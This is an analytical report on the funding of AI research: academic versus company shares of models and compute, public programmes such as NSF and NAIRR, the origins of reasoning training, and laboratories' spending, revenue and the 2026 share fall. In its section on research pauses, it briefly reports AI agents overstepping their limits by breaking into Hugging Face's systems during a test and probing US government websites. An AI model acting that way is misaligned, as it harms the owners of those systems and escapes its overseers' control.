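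Companies made 87 (91.6%) of the 95 models from 2025 on Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies and universities made five together, and universities made one on their own. Epoch AI selects models for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for heavy citation. The survey's online edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), counts more models from both the United States and China, but companies' share is still above 90%.

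The list leaves out the thousands of small models that university groups train for a single experiment, so it is poor evidence of who has the ideas. The split is very different for AI papers. Universities wrote 68.1% of those published in 2024 and companies wrote 11.5%. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

Companies are probably still doing science but publishing less of what they find. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the code that trained them. A discovery that stays inside a company collects no citations, so counts of papers probably overstate the universities' share of the science.

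AI research shifted towards companies over about a decade. According to MIT Sloan, a 2023 paper in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies' share of the ten biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition and translation, a company, alone or with a university, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. Thompson had worried that academics would get "priced out", and concluded that this was happening.

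*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which Tamay Besiroglu co-wrote before he helped found Mechanize, covers 650 notable models and uses a broader definition of a large model, counting those in the top quarter for compute among similar models. Company-only teams trained about 81% of these large models in 2022. This is lower than 96% mainly because the top quarter includes many more models than the top ten. The paper also finds signs that the gap between companies and universities is smaller in China.

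### The chips a university researcher can use

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked natural language processing researchers how many GPUs they could use. They reported about 11,200 in total. Fifteen people, 6.6% of the sample, had access to 85.6% of the GPUs, or roughly 640 each on average, while 87.8% of the sample shared 9.7%, or five or six each. These totals are rough because colleagues who share a cluster may have counted the same GPUs twice. Researchers at large companies had more GPUs than those at universities, but people at small companies did not have many more than students.

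*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academics about which chips their universities offered, how long they could use them and how much they could spend on renting more. The title refers to the choice academics face when they want to train a model from scratch. They can find the money for more chips or wait months for a few to finish the training. At $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a model known for its low training cost, used 56 times as many.

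Public supercomputers have not closed the gap in compute between universities and companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* describes an academic project that used the machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and still had less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model. Canada has run a national computing service for its academics for about a decade. According to the *Science* paper, academics' demand for GPUs grew 25-fold from 2013, and the service could meet only a fifth of it.

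### Public money for AI research

American agencies and researchers disagree about how much the government spends on AI research, mostly because they draw the boundary in different places.

| What the count covers | Amount for 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), by its own count | $636 million |
| AI research at all agencies in the federal computing research programme (NITRD) | $2.98 billion |
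| AI-related grants, contracts and similar agreements, by Stanford's count | $5.86 billion |

The first two figures come from NSF and NITRD and cover the financial year. Stanford HAI compiled the third from federal spending records. It attributes 37.6% of that year's AI grants, or about $1.9 billion, to NSF, which is three times what NSF reports. Stanford's method probably includes many projects that use AI as a tool for something else, which NSF would file under biology or engineering.

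Even the largest count of public funding is small beside private investment in American AI, which Stanford HAI puts at $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly 50 times the public total for 2024. Individual public grants are also small. Half of the AI-related grants since 2013 were for less than $304,000, which might pay a doctoral student for a few years. The Department of Health and Human Services, which funds medical research, awarded slightly more AI grant money than NSF in 2024, so much of the total probably went to medical uses of AI.

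NSF's 2026 budget for all the sciences it supports is $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers. Anthropic spent more than that on compute in the third quarter alone. NSF awarded 21% fewer grants in the 2025 financial year than the year before.

The president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding to $3.9 billion. APS News (2026) reports that the request again names AI as a priority, but AAU, the association of leading American research universities, found that it would also cut AI programmes substantially. Granted AI, a company blog, puts the cut to basic AI research at 32%, a figure that needs checking against NSF's own tables. Congress decides the budget, and it rejected similar cuts for 2026, according to George Mason University. Even if it rejects these cuts, the annual uncertainty makes it hard for a university to promise anyone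 a job or a computer for five years. Anthropic, by contrast, has signed contracts for compute up to 2045.

### Public computers

The United States has tried to give academics compute directly. In 2023 an official task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a smaller pilot in January 2024. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, with contributions from over 25 companies, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, but Congress had still not passed a law establishing NAIRR.

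NSF admits that access to AI infrastructure is "highly uneven" across the country, and in August it announced up to ten regional hubs. Each will get $4 million to $12 million over five years to coordinate its members and train staff. According to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026), the colleges, companies, foundations and state governments in each hub must find the computing themselves. New York already has a similar consortium, Empire AI, which has switched on a machine that *Expanding Access to Academic Research*, from Governor Hochul's office, calls the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

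The table compares some of these programmes with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day.

| Public programme | Cost | Time OpenAI takes to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of NSF's AI research, request for 2026 | $655 million for one year | 5 days |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed it | $2.6 billion over six years | 19 days |
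| Regional AI hubs | About $100 million over five years | 18 hours |
| Open models for science, from NSF and Nvidia | $152 million | 27 hours |
| Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech | $20 million from NSF | Under 4 hours |

The Nexus figure is from CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*, and the open-models figure is from an NSF bulletin. The comparison is a little unfair to the public side, because part of OpenAI's compute serves customers. If research uses 70% of that compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, OpenAI's spending on research compute matches NSF's yearly AI budget in a week instead of five days. But most of NSF's money pays people, so its spending on compute is smaller still.

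In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. OpenAI had roughly 300 times as much computing power at the end of that year. The British government has promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a larger plan, a €20 billion fund for about four "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have a meaningful fraction of the computing power OpenAI already owns or rents, though private partners would pay most of the cost.

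The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in late 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific discovery at the national laboratories. One of its awards went to 32 partners, led by Idaho National Laboratory, that will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear power plants (The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility* (2026)). Like NSF's hubs, the mission uses AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. Public funders could therefore spend far more on AI without paying for any research that aims at AGI.

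### What the laboratories take from universities

Some useful research needs little compute. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which reorders one of a language model's main calculations so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory and gets the same result faster. Developers soon built the method into most of the software that trains large models. A laboratory with a billion-dollar compute bill gains far more from such an improvement than the university that invented it.

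Evaluation is also cheap. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults that users had reported in public software projects. The best model at the time fixed about 2% of them. For the next two years laboratories advertised new models with their SWE-bench scores, so a university's test influenced what some of the world's richest companies tried to improve.

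The value of theory is harder to see. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin of Ohio State University and his colleagues helped to explain why a network with far more parameters than training examples can still do well on new data, contrary to older statistical theory. Companies were already building such networks because they worked.

Perhaps the largest contribution universities and public programmes make is training researchers, most of whom companies then hire. Of the new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went to companies and 31.59% stayed in universities, according to Stanford HAI. In 2004, 21% went to companies. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of new doctorates rose 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that all of the growth went to academia. This seems inconsistent with its finding that companies' share stayed flat, since a flat share of a larger total means more people.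 Staff are already one of the largest costs of building a model, and companies would have to pay even more if they also had to train everyone from the start.

### Where reasoning training came from

AIMBE claims that NSF-funded research laid the foundation for ChatGPT. Advocates of public funding often make such claims, which are easy to make because every invention builds on earlier work. Tracing one current method back step by step is a better test. Reasoning models are a good case because they account for much of the recent rise in capability and because DeepSeek published how it trained R1.

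DeepSeek gave the model a problem with a known answer, such as a maths question, and had it write several solutions. A program checked each one and gave it a reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then made the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

(r − average r) × ∇ log p

where r is the solution's reward, the average covers all the attempts at that problem, and p is the probability that the model gives to the solution. The last term, ∇ log p, is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that probability fastest. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (DeepSeek also rescales these numbers by how much the rewards vary.) When all eight are right, the pushes are zero, because the model has nothing to learn from that problem.

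| Year | Step | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Ronald Williams publishes the basic rule, including the subtraction of an average | Northeastern University |
| 2015 | John Schulman and colleagues limit how far one update can change the model, which makes training stable | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2017 | Schulman and others find a simpler way to impose the limit | OpenAI, then a charity |
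| 2022 | Eric Zelikman and colleagues train a model on its own reasoning when it reaches the right answer | Stanford and Google |
| 2024 | Zhihong Shao and colleagues use the average over a group of attempts, so that training no longer needs a second model to predict rewards | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking universities |
| 2025 | DeepSeek trains R1 with the method | DeepSeek |

Researchers without a profit-seeking employer took the first three steps, and universities had a part in the next two, so the claim that academic work contributes to frontier AI holds up well for this method. But the process took 33 years, and nobody in 1992 could have used Williams's rule to make a language model reason, because no language model was good enough to start from until companies paid to build one.

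Google's researchers designed the transformer, building on work on "attention" by Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws for language models in 2020, after it had started taking investors' money. Discovering them meant training many models of increasing size, and few universities could have afforded the larger ones. Academics seem to do best with ideas they can test on a small model, while company laboratories have an advantage in studying anything that appears only at scale. As companies disclose less, universities will also find it harder to improve on the laboratories' work.

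### Too little incentive or too little money

People who think AGI research needs a large reward can cite universities as evidence. Academics have had good ideas, able students and public money for decades, yet in 2025 they produced only one notable model on their own. Others argue that this shows only the effect of lacking a large budget. A physics department can't build a particle accelerator either, but governments have built several without expecting a profit.

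Companies usually have both the budget and the financial incentive, so the effect of each is easier to see where researchers had only one. In 2022, more than 1,000 volunteers in BigScience, a project coordinated by the start-up Hugging Face, trained a language model named BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The organisers valued the free computing time at roughly €3 million. This gave people who expected no profit a compute budget similar to a company's at the time of GPT-3. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, but it came two years later and trailed the best company models in tests.

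A more recent case is OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that leads the $152 million programme in the table above. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of its training data. But on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the report's chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1% and the other models between 91.3% and 95.7%. OLMo 3 therefore made at least two and a half times as many mistakes as each of the others.

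BLOOM and OLMo suggest that researchers without a profit motive can use small budgets to build models that trail the frontier. This favours the view that a lack of money, rather than the lack of a profit motive, holds them back, but it can't show that the same researchers would lead with more money. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* notes that doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams, while frontier models need large groups of engineers working on one system for months. A state that wanted to build a frontier model would probably do better to use a national laboratory than a university. It would also have to compete with company pay.

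A stronger reply from supporters of the incentive explanation is that the two explanations may not be separate. Companies have enormous budgets because investors expect enormous profits, and governments have had since 2020 to match those budgets and have not. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs its member states roughly $1.5 billion a year, about 11 days of OpenAI's compute budget. A public AGI project would therefore need money on the scale of a defence programme, far more than governments normally give to science.

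Governments have reasons to consider heavy public spending. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* quotes a 2021 conclusion by an American national security commission that the consolidation of the AI industry "threatens U.S. technological competitiveness". According to the Science paper, companies and public or charitable funders have split the cost of drug research roughly evenly in recent decades, so heavy public spending can coexist with a profitable industry. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said when he welcomed the NSF hubs that "no federal program" could match the scale of compute that regional partners could reach by pooling their resources. The earlier comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests that Congress could fund far more than the hubs if it chose to.

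Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, about $8 billion a year. Those firms aimed to make a profit, so their progress doesn't show what public money can achieve without a financial incentive. A frontier model trained at one of Europe's gigafactories wouldn't show this either, because the private partners who paid for most of the facility would presumably have expected a return.

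## Whether research follows commercial demand

Companies' spending gives some evidence of whether customers or expectations drive their research. If customers drive it, spending should rise after sales do, researchers should work on what sells, and research should shrink when customers buy less. If expectations drive it, spending should rise before sales do and depend on how optimistic investors are.

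### Spending and sales since 2019

| | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI spending | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No product | Not public | Not yet founded | Not yet founded |
| 2020 | First product, in June | Not public | Not yet founded | Not yet founded |
| 2021 | Small | Not public | No product | Not public |
| 2022 | About $30 million | Over $500 million, all costs | No public product | Not public |
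| 2023 | No audited figure | No audited figure | $41 million | $433 million |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $5 billion, research compute | $386 million | About $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $9 billion, research compute | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion |
| 2026 | $35 billion, forecast | $50 billion, all compute, planned | $33.2 billion, nine months | $18.8 billion, nine months |

Anthropic's yearly revenue comes from CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, and its 2025 compute bill comes from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 revenue comes from Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, a Romanian article that repeats Reuters reporting. Fortune published OpenAI's 2022 figures in early 2023, taken from documents the company had shown investors. The two spending columns measure different things because Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024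 and 2025 cover only research, while Anthropic's figures include the compute used to serve customers.

OpenAI had hardly any customers when it did the research behind ChatGPT, so they cannot have paid for it. Anthropic's compute bill was more than ten times its revenue in 2023 and about six times in 2024. It also lost money on the customers it had. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives a gross margin of minus 94% for 2024, which means Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar of sales.

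Schmookler found that railway inventions followed purchases of railway equipment, whereas the AI laboratories spent on research before they had sales. That early spending must have rested on expectation, but its timing doesn't show what investors expected, because someone who foresaw only a popular chatbot would have invested at the same point as someone who foresaw AGI.

Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has since caught up with their spending on research compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent at least $1.03 on compute for training, research and internal use for every dollar of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that a year later it spent at least 36 cents. OpenAI's research compute fell from about $1.35 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to 69 cents in 2025. Neither company cut its research. Anthropic's research compute grew about fivefold between the two half-years, while its revenue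 grew fourteenfold.

These figures make research look more dependent on current sales than it was, because a company records the cost of compute when the chips become available but orders them much earlier. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion, so it probably placed many of the orders between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue for all of 2024 was a fourteenth of that bill.

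Newer orders do seem to follow sales. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, while its revenue grew rapidly. The company had not expected this growth. In November 2025, The Decoder reported that Anthropic forecast $15.2 billion in revenue for all of 2026, and it passed that figure in the first half. Demand then led Anthropic to spend more than it had planned, though it had needed several years of speculative research to develop a product that customers would buy.

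### The risk of buying a year early

Ordering so far ahead is financially risky. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that if growth came a year late, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue buys enough compute for its sales to grow tenfold, to $100 billion. If sales grow only fivefold, it has $50 billion in revenue and still has to pay for all the compute. The table uses an assumed compute cost of 60% of the sales the compute can support, close to Anthropic's ratio in the third quarter of 2026, and an invented figure of $15 billion for other costs.

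| Capacity bought for | Demand grows | Sales | Compute | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth | Tenfold | $100 billion | $60 billion | $25 billion profit |
| Tenfold growth | Fivefold | $50 billion | $60 billion | $25 billion loss |
| Fivefold growth | Fivefold | $50 billion | $30 billion | $5 billion profit |
| Fivefold growth | Tenfold | $50 billion | $30 billion | $5 billion profit |

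In the last case, the company also turns away $50 billion of business, and those customers may stay with a rival. On average, the large order is more profitable than the small one only if the chance of tenfold growth is above 60%. A company that can't survive a $25 billion loss should want a higher chance.

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew 47%. Four quarters at that pace would multiply it by about 4.6, roughly Amodei's bad case. But Anthropic now has more than $200 billion in cash, so one disappointing year probably wouldn't bankrupt it.

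OpenAI has less room for error. By April 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues she worried it might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly, according to *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. She and Sam Altman said in a joint statement that they agreed on buying as much compute as they could.

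A shortfall in sales could speed up research for a while. Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of chips and has to pay for much of that capacity regardless of sales. Researchers could therefore use the chips that customers didn't, until the company ran low on cash.

### Coding and the choice of what to research

Anthropic concentrated early on training its models to write code, which CNA credits with bringing the company a steady stream of business customers. Its annualized revenue reached $3 billion by the end of May 2025, up from $2 billion two months earlier, and Mediafax names code generation as a key reason. Its consumer chatbot had only about 2% of ChatGPT's traffic. In December 2025, annualized revenue from its programming tool Claude Code alone reached $1 billion, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*.

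OpenAI changed its priorities in response to commercial demand. Early in 2026, it missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business and coding customers to Anthropic (Mint). Its executives decided to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business products, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*. It cut back its video generator, Sora, while its coding tool, Codex, grew quickly.

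When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it described models that simulate the physical world as an important milestone on the way to AGI. If OpenAI believed that, commercial pressure led it to give up some AGI research. OpenAI might reply that coding is a faster route to AGI.

In November 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman warned staff that OpenAI's revenue growth could slow to between 5% and 10%, but still asked them to put particular weight on basic research into superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He accepted that the company might fall behind for a time in some areas. Banker's *Успехът на Google на пазара на AI забавя плановете на OpenAI* (2025), a Bulgarian article, relays this from The Information. Within weeks, however, he declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT. He shelved plans for advertising, shopping agents and a personal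 assistant. These known cuts protected OpenAI's main product from its other products, but they don't show what happened to long-term research.

Customers' budgets also influence which models a laboratory releases. In 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for its largest model, $15 for its medium one and $4 for its smallest. It had promised a new large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for that year but did not release it. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that large training runs were disappointing the laboratories. But SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had trained the model successfully and was using it to improve the medium one, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. If SemiAnalysis was right, buyers' reluctance to pay for a large model changed what Anthropic sold but did not stop it from training frontier models.

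Coding is a poor test of whether commercial demand directs research, because the laboratories also want coding models for their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's own work moving from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. It envisages a next stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train new models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

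Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must close the loop, meaning have its models train their successors, to stay competitive (thezvi). Customers leave for better models, so competition gives Anthropic a reason to build such a model even though customers have not asked for one. The prospectus also lists this research as a danger, because capabilities might advance faster than the company can develop safety measures (Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*).

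Commercial success may also have narrowed the field. In 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet complained on a podcast that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and that researchers had explored more directions when there were far fewer of them. He thinks language models lead away from AGI. If he is right, commercial money is funding a great deal of research but slowing progress towards AGI. Most leading laboratories disagree, and the gains since 2024 support their view, but if nearly everyone works on the same approach, the field would be slow to notice a better one.

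### What happened when the money stopped before

AI funding has collapsed twice. People call those periods AI winters, and they had different causes.

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI research. He reported in 1973 that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council cut its support, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh. AI had almost no customers at the time, so commercial demand had little to do with the cut. Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which provided £350 million of public and private money for computing research, after Japan had announced an ambitious computer project.

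The second collapse was commercial. Expert systems store a specialist's knowledge as rules, for example that a certain computer needs a certain cable. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check customers' orders, which saved the company $40 million a year by a widely quoted estimate. Other companies bought expert systems and special machines to run them. The systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for the machines collapsed because ordinary workstations had become as fast and much cheaper. The American government's defence research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time.

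When the market for expert systems crashed, the research closest to the products being sold suffered most. Neural network research survived because Hinton's and LeCun's funders had never depended on that market.

Neural network research survived the 1987 crash in the AI market, which gives some support to the view that research would survive a crash now. The comparison is weak in one respect. Researchers in 1987 could train a neural network on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, and nearly everyone who can pay for those chips depends on the market that would crash.

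### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, set a record on 6 October 2026, and AI shares began to fall soon afterwards. By 25 November the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies, had briefly fallen 20% below its peak, and an index of chip makers was down more than 43% from June (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*). Seven of the largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks (The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*). Investors worried about debt and rising costs, and about stricter regulation after Democrats won the midterm elections.

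Share prices are a noisy measure of what investors think research is worth. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November, 11% below what the company had sold them for the week before. Five days later they closed at $106.45, and nothing known about its research explains the 44% rise.

A smaller fall in AI stocks in November 2025 had no lasting effect. Tangermann reported in *Dark Clouds Suddenly Gathering Over AI Industry* that Nvidia's shares had dropped 7% in a week and Meta's almost 17% in about two weeks. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had raised $122 billion.

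This time OpenAI has struggled. It had to lower the target for its autumn funding round because some investors reduced their commitments during the sell-off (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). In early December it was still trying to complete the round, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than in September and almost a fifth below its own fourth-quarter forecast, according to *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026), a news digest that relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

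OpenAI is using up cash faster than it planned. ynet, citing The Information, puts its expected cash use at about $45 billion in 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, the roughly $15 billion it had raised by mid-November would last four months, though it also has money left from March. The 2027 forecast is based on revenue tripling to $105 billion (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). If revenue fell a fifth short of that and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would use about $61 billion.

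OpenAI had not publicly cut its research by early December, and the $40 billion forecast implies that it doesn't intend to cut much. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will have to. If it orders its capacity as far ahead as Anthropic does, it chose most of its 2027 compute before the sell-off, and weaker funding would start to affect its research in late 2027. It could also borrow, but it has no credit rating, so loans would be expensive.

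OpenAI made its largest visible cut to planned spending before the fall. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, after Altman had spoken of up to $1.4 trillion. It tied the new plan more closely to expected revenue, which it put at more than $280 billion for 2030 (Ekonomist's *OpenAI’dan 800 milyar dolarlık revizyon*, a Turkish article that repeats CNBC's reporting). The cut may be smaller than it looks because the two totals cover different periods. Tangermann's earlier article spreads the $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, while $600 billion over five years is $120 billion a year.

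Anthropic raised about $105 billion in the same weeks that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. Both companies say they are trying to build AGI or something like it, and both have models at the frontier. Anthropic's customers cover nearly all its costs, while OpenAI's cover less than half. OpenAI's backers also complained about its valuation and unclear figures, so sales can't explain the whole difference. Even so, when investors became nervous, they seem to have given more weight to current sales than to what AGI might earn later.

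### Pausing with money in the bank

In 2026 both laboratories also slowed their research for reasons unrelated to money. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the end of August. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. It also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

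OpenAI could have afforded to continue on the money it raised in March. The decisions may also have reduced its sales. Its revenue stopped growing around when it shelved GPT-6.1, though Ghosts in the Machine attributes the stall to a disappointing later model, GPT-6.2, and to competition from Anthropic.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company needed time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, which means making it behave as people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security and alignment and is moving more than 100 others (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

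Six weeks is a short pause, but Amodei called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is more than thezvi expected a month earlier, when he read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. Amodei still opposes a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Rivalry therefore limits how long a company will pause, even if it has plenty of money and doubts about safety.

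Governments can also try to stop particular lines of research. The US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to press reports that Ghosts in the Machine relayed on 4 December.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have been part of a wider recovery, or investors may have feared regulation more than a late model. Nobody yet knows whether a laboratory short of cash, as OpenAI may soon be, would also delay a model.
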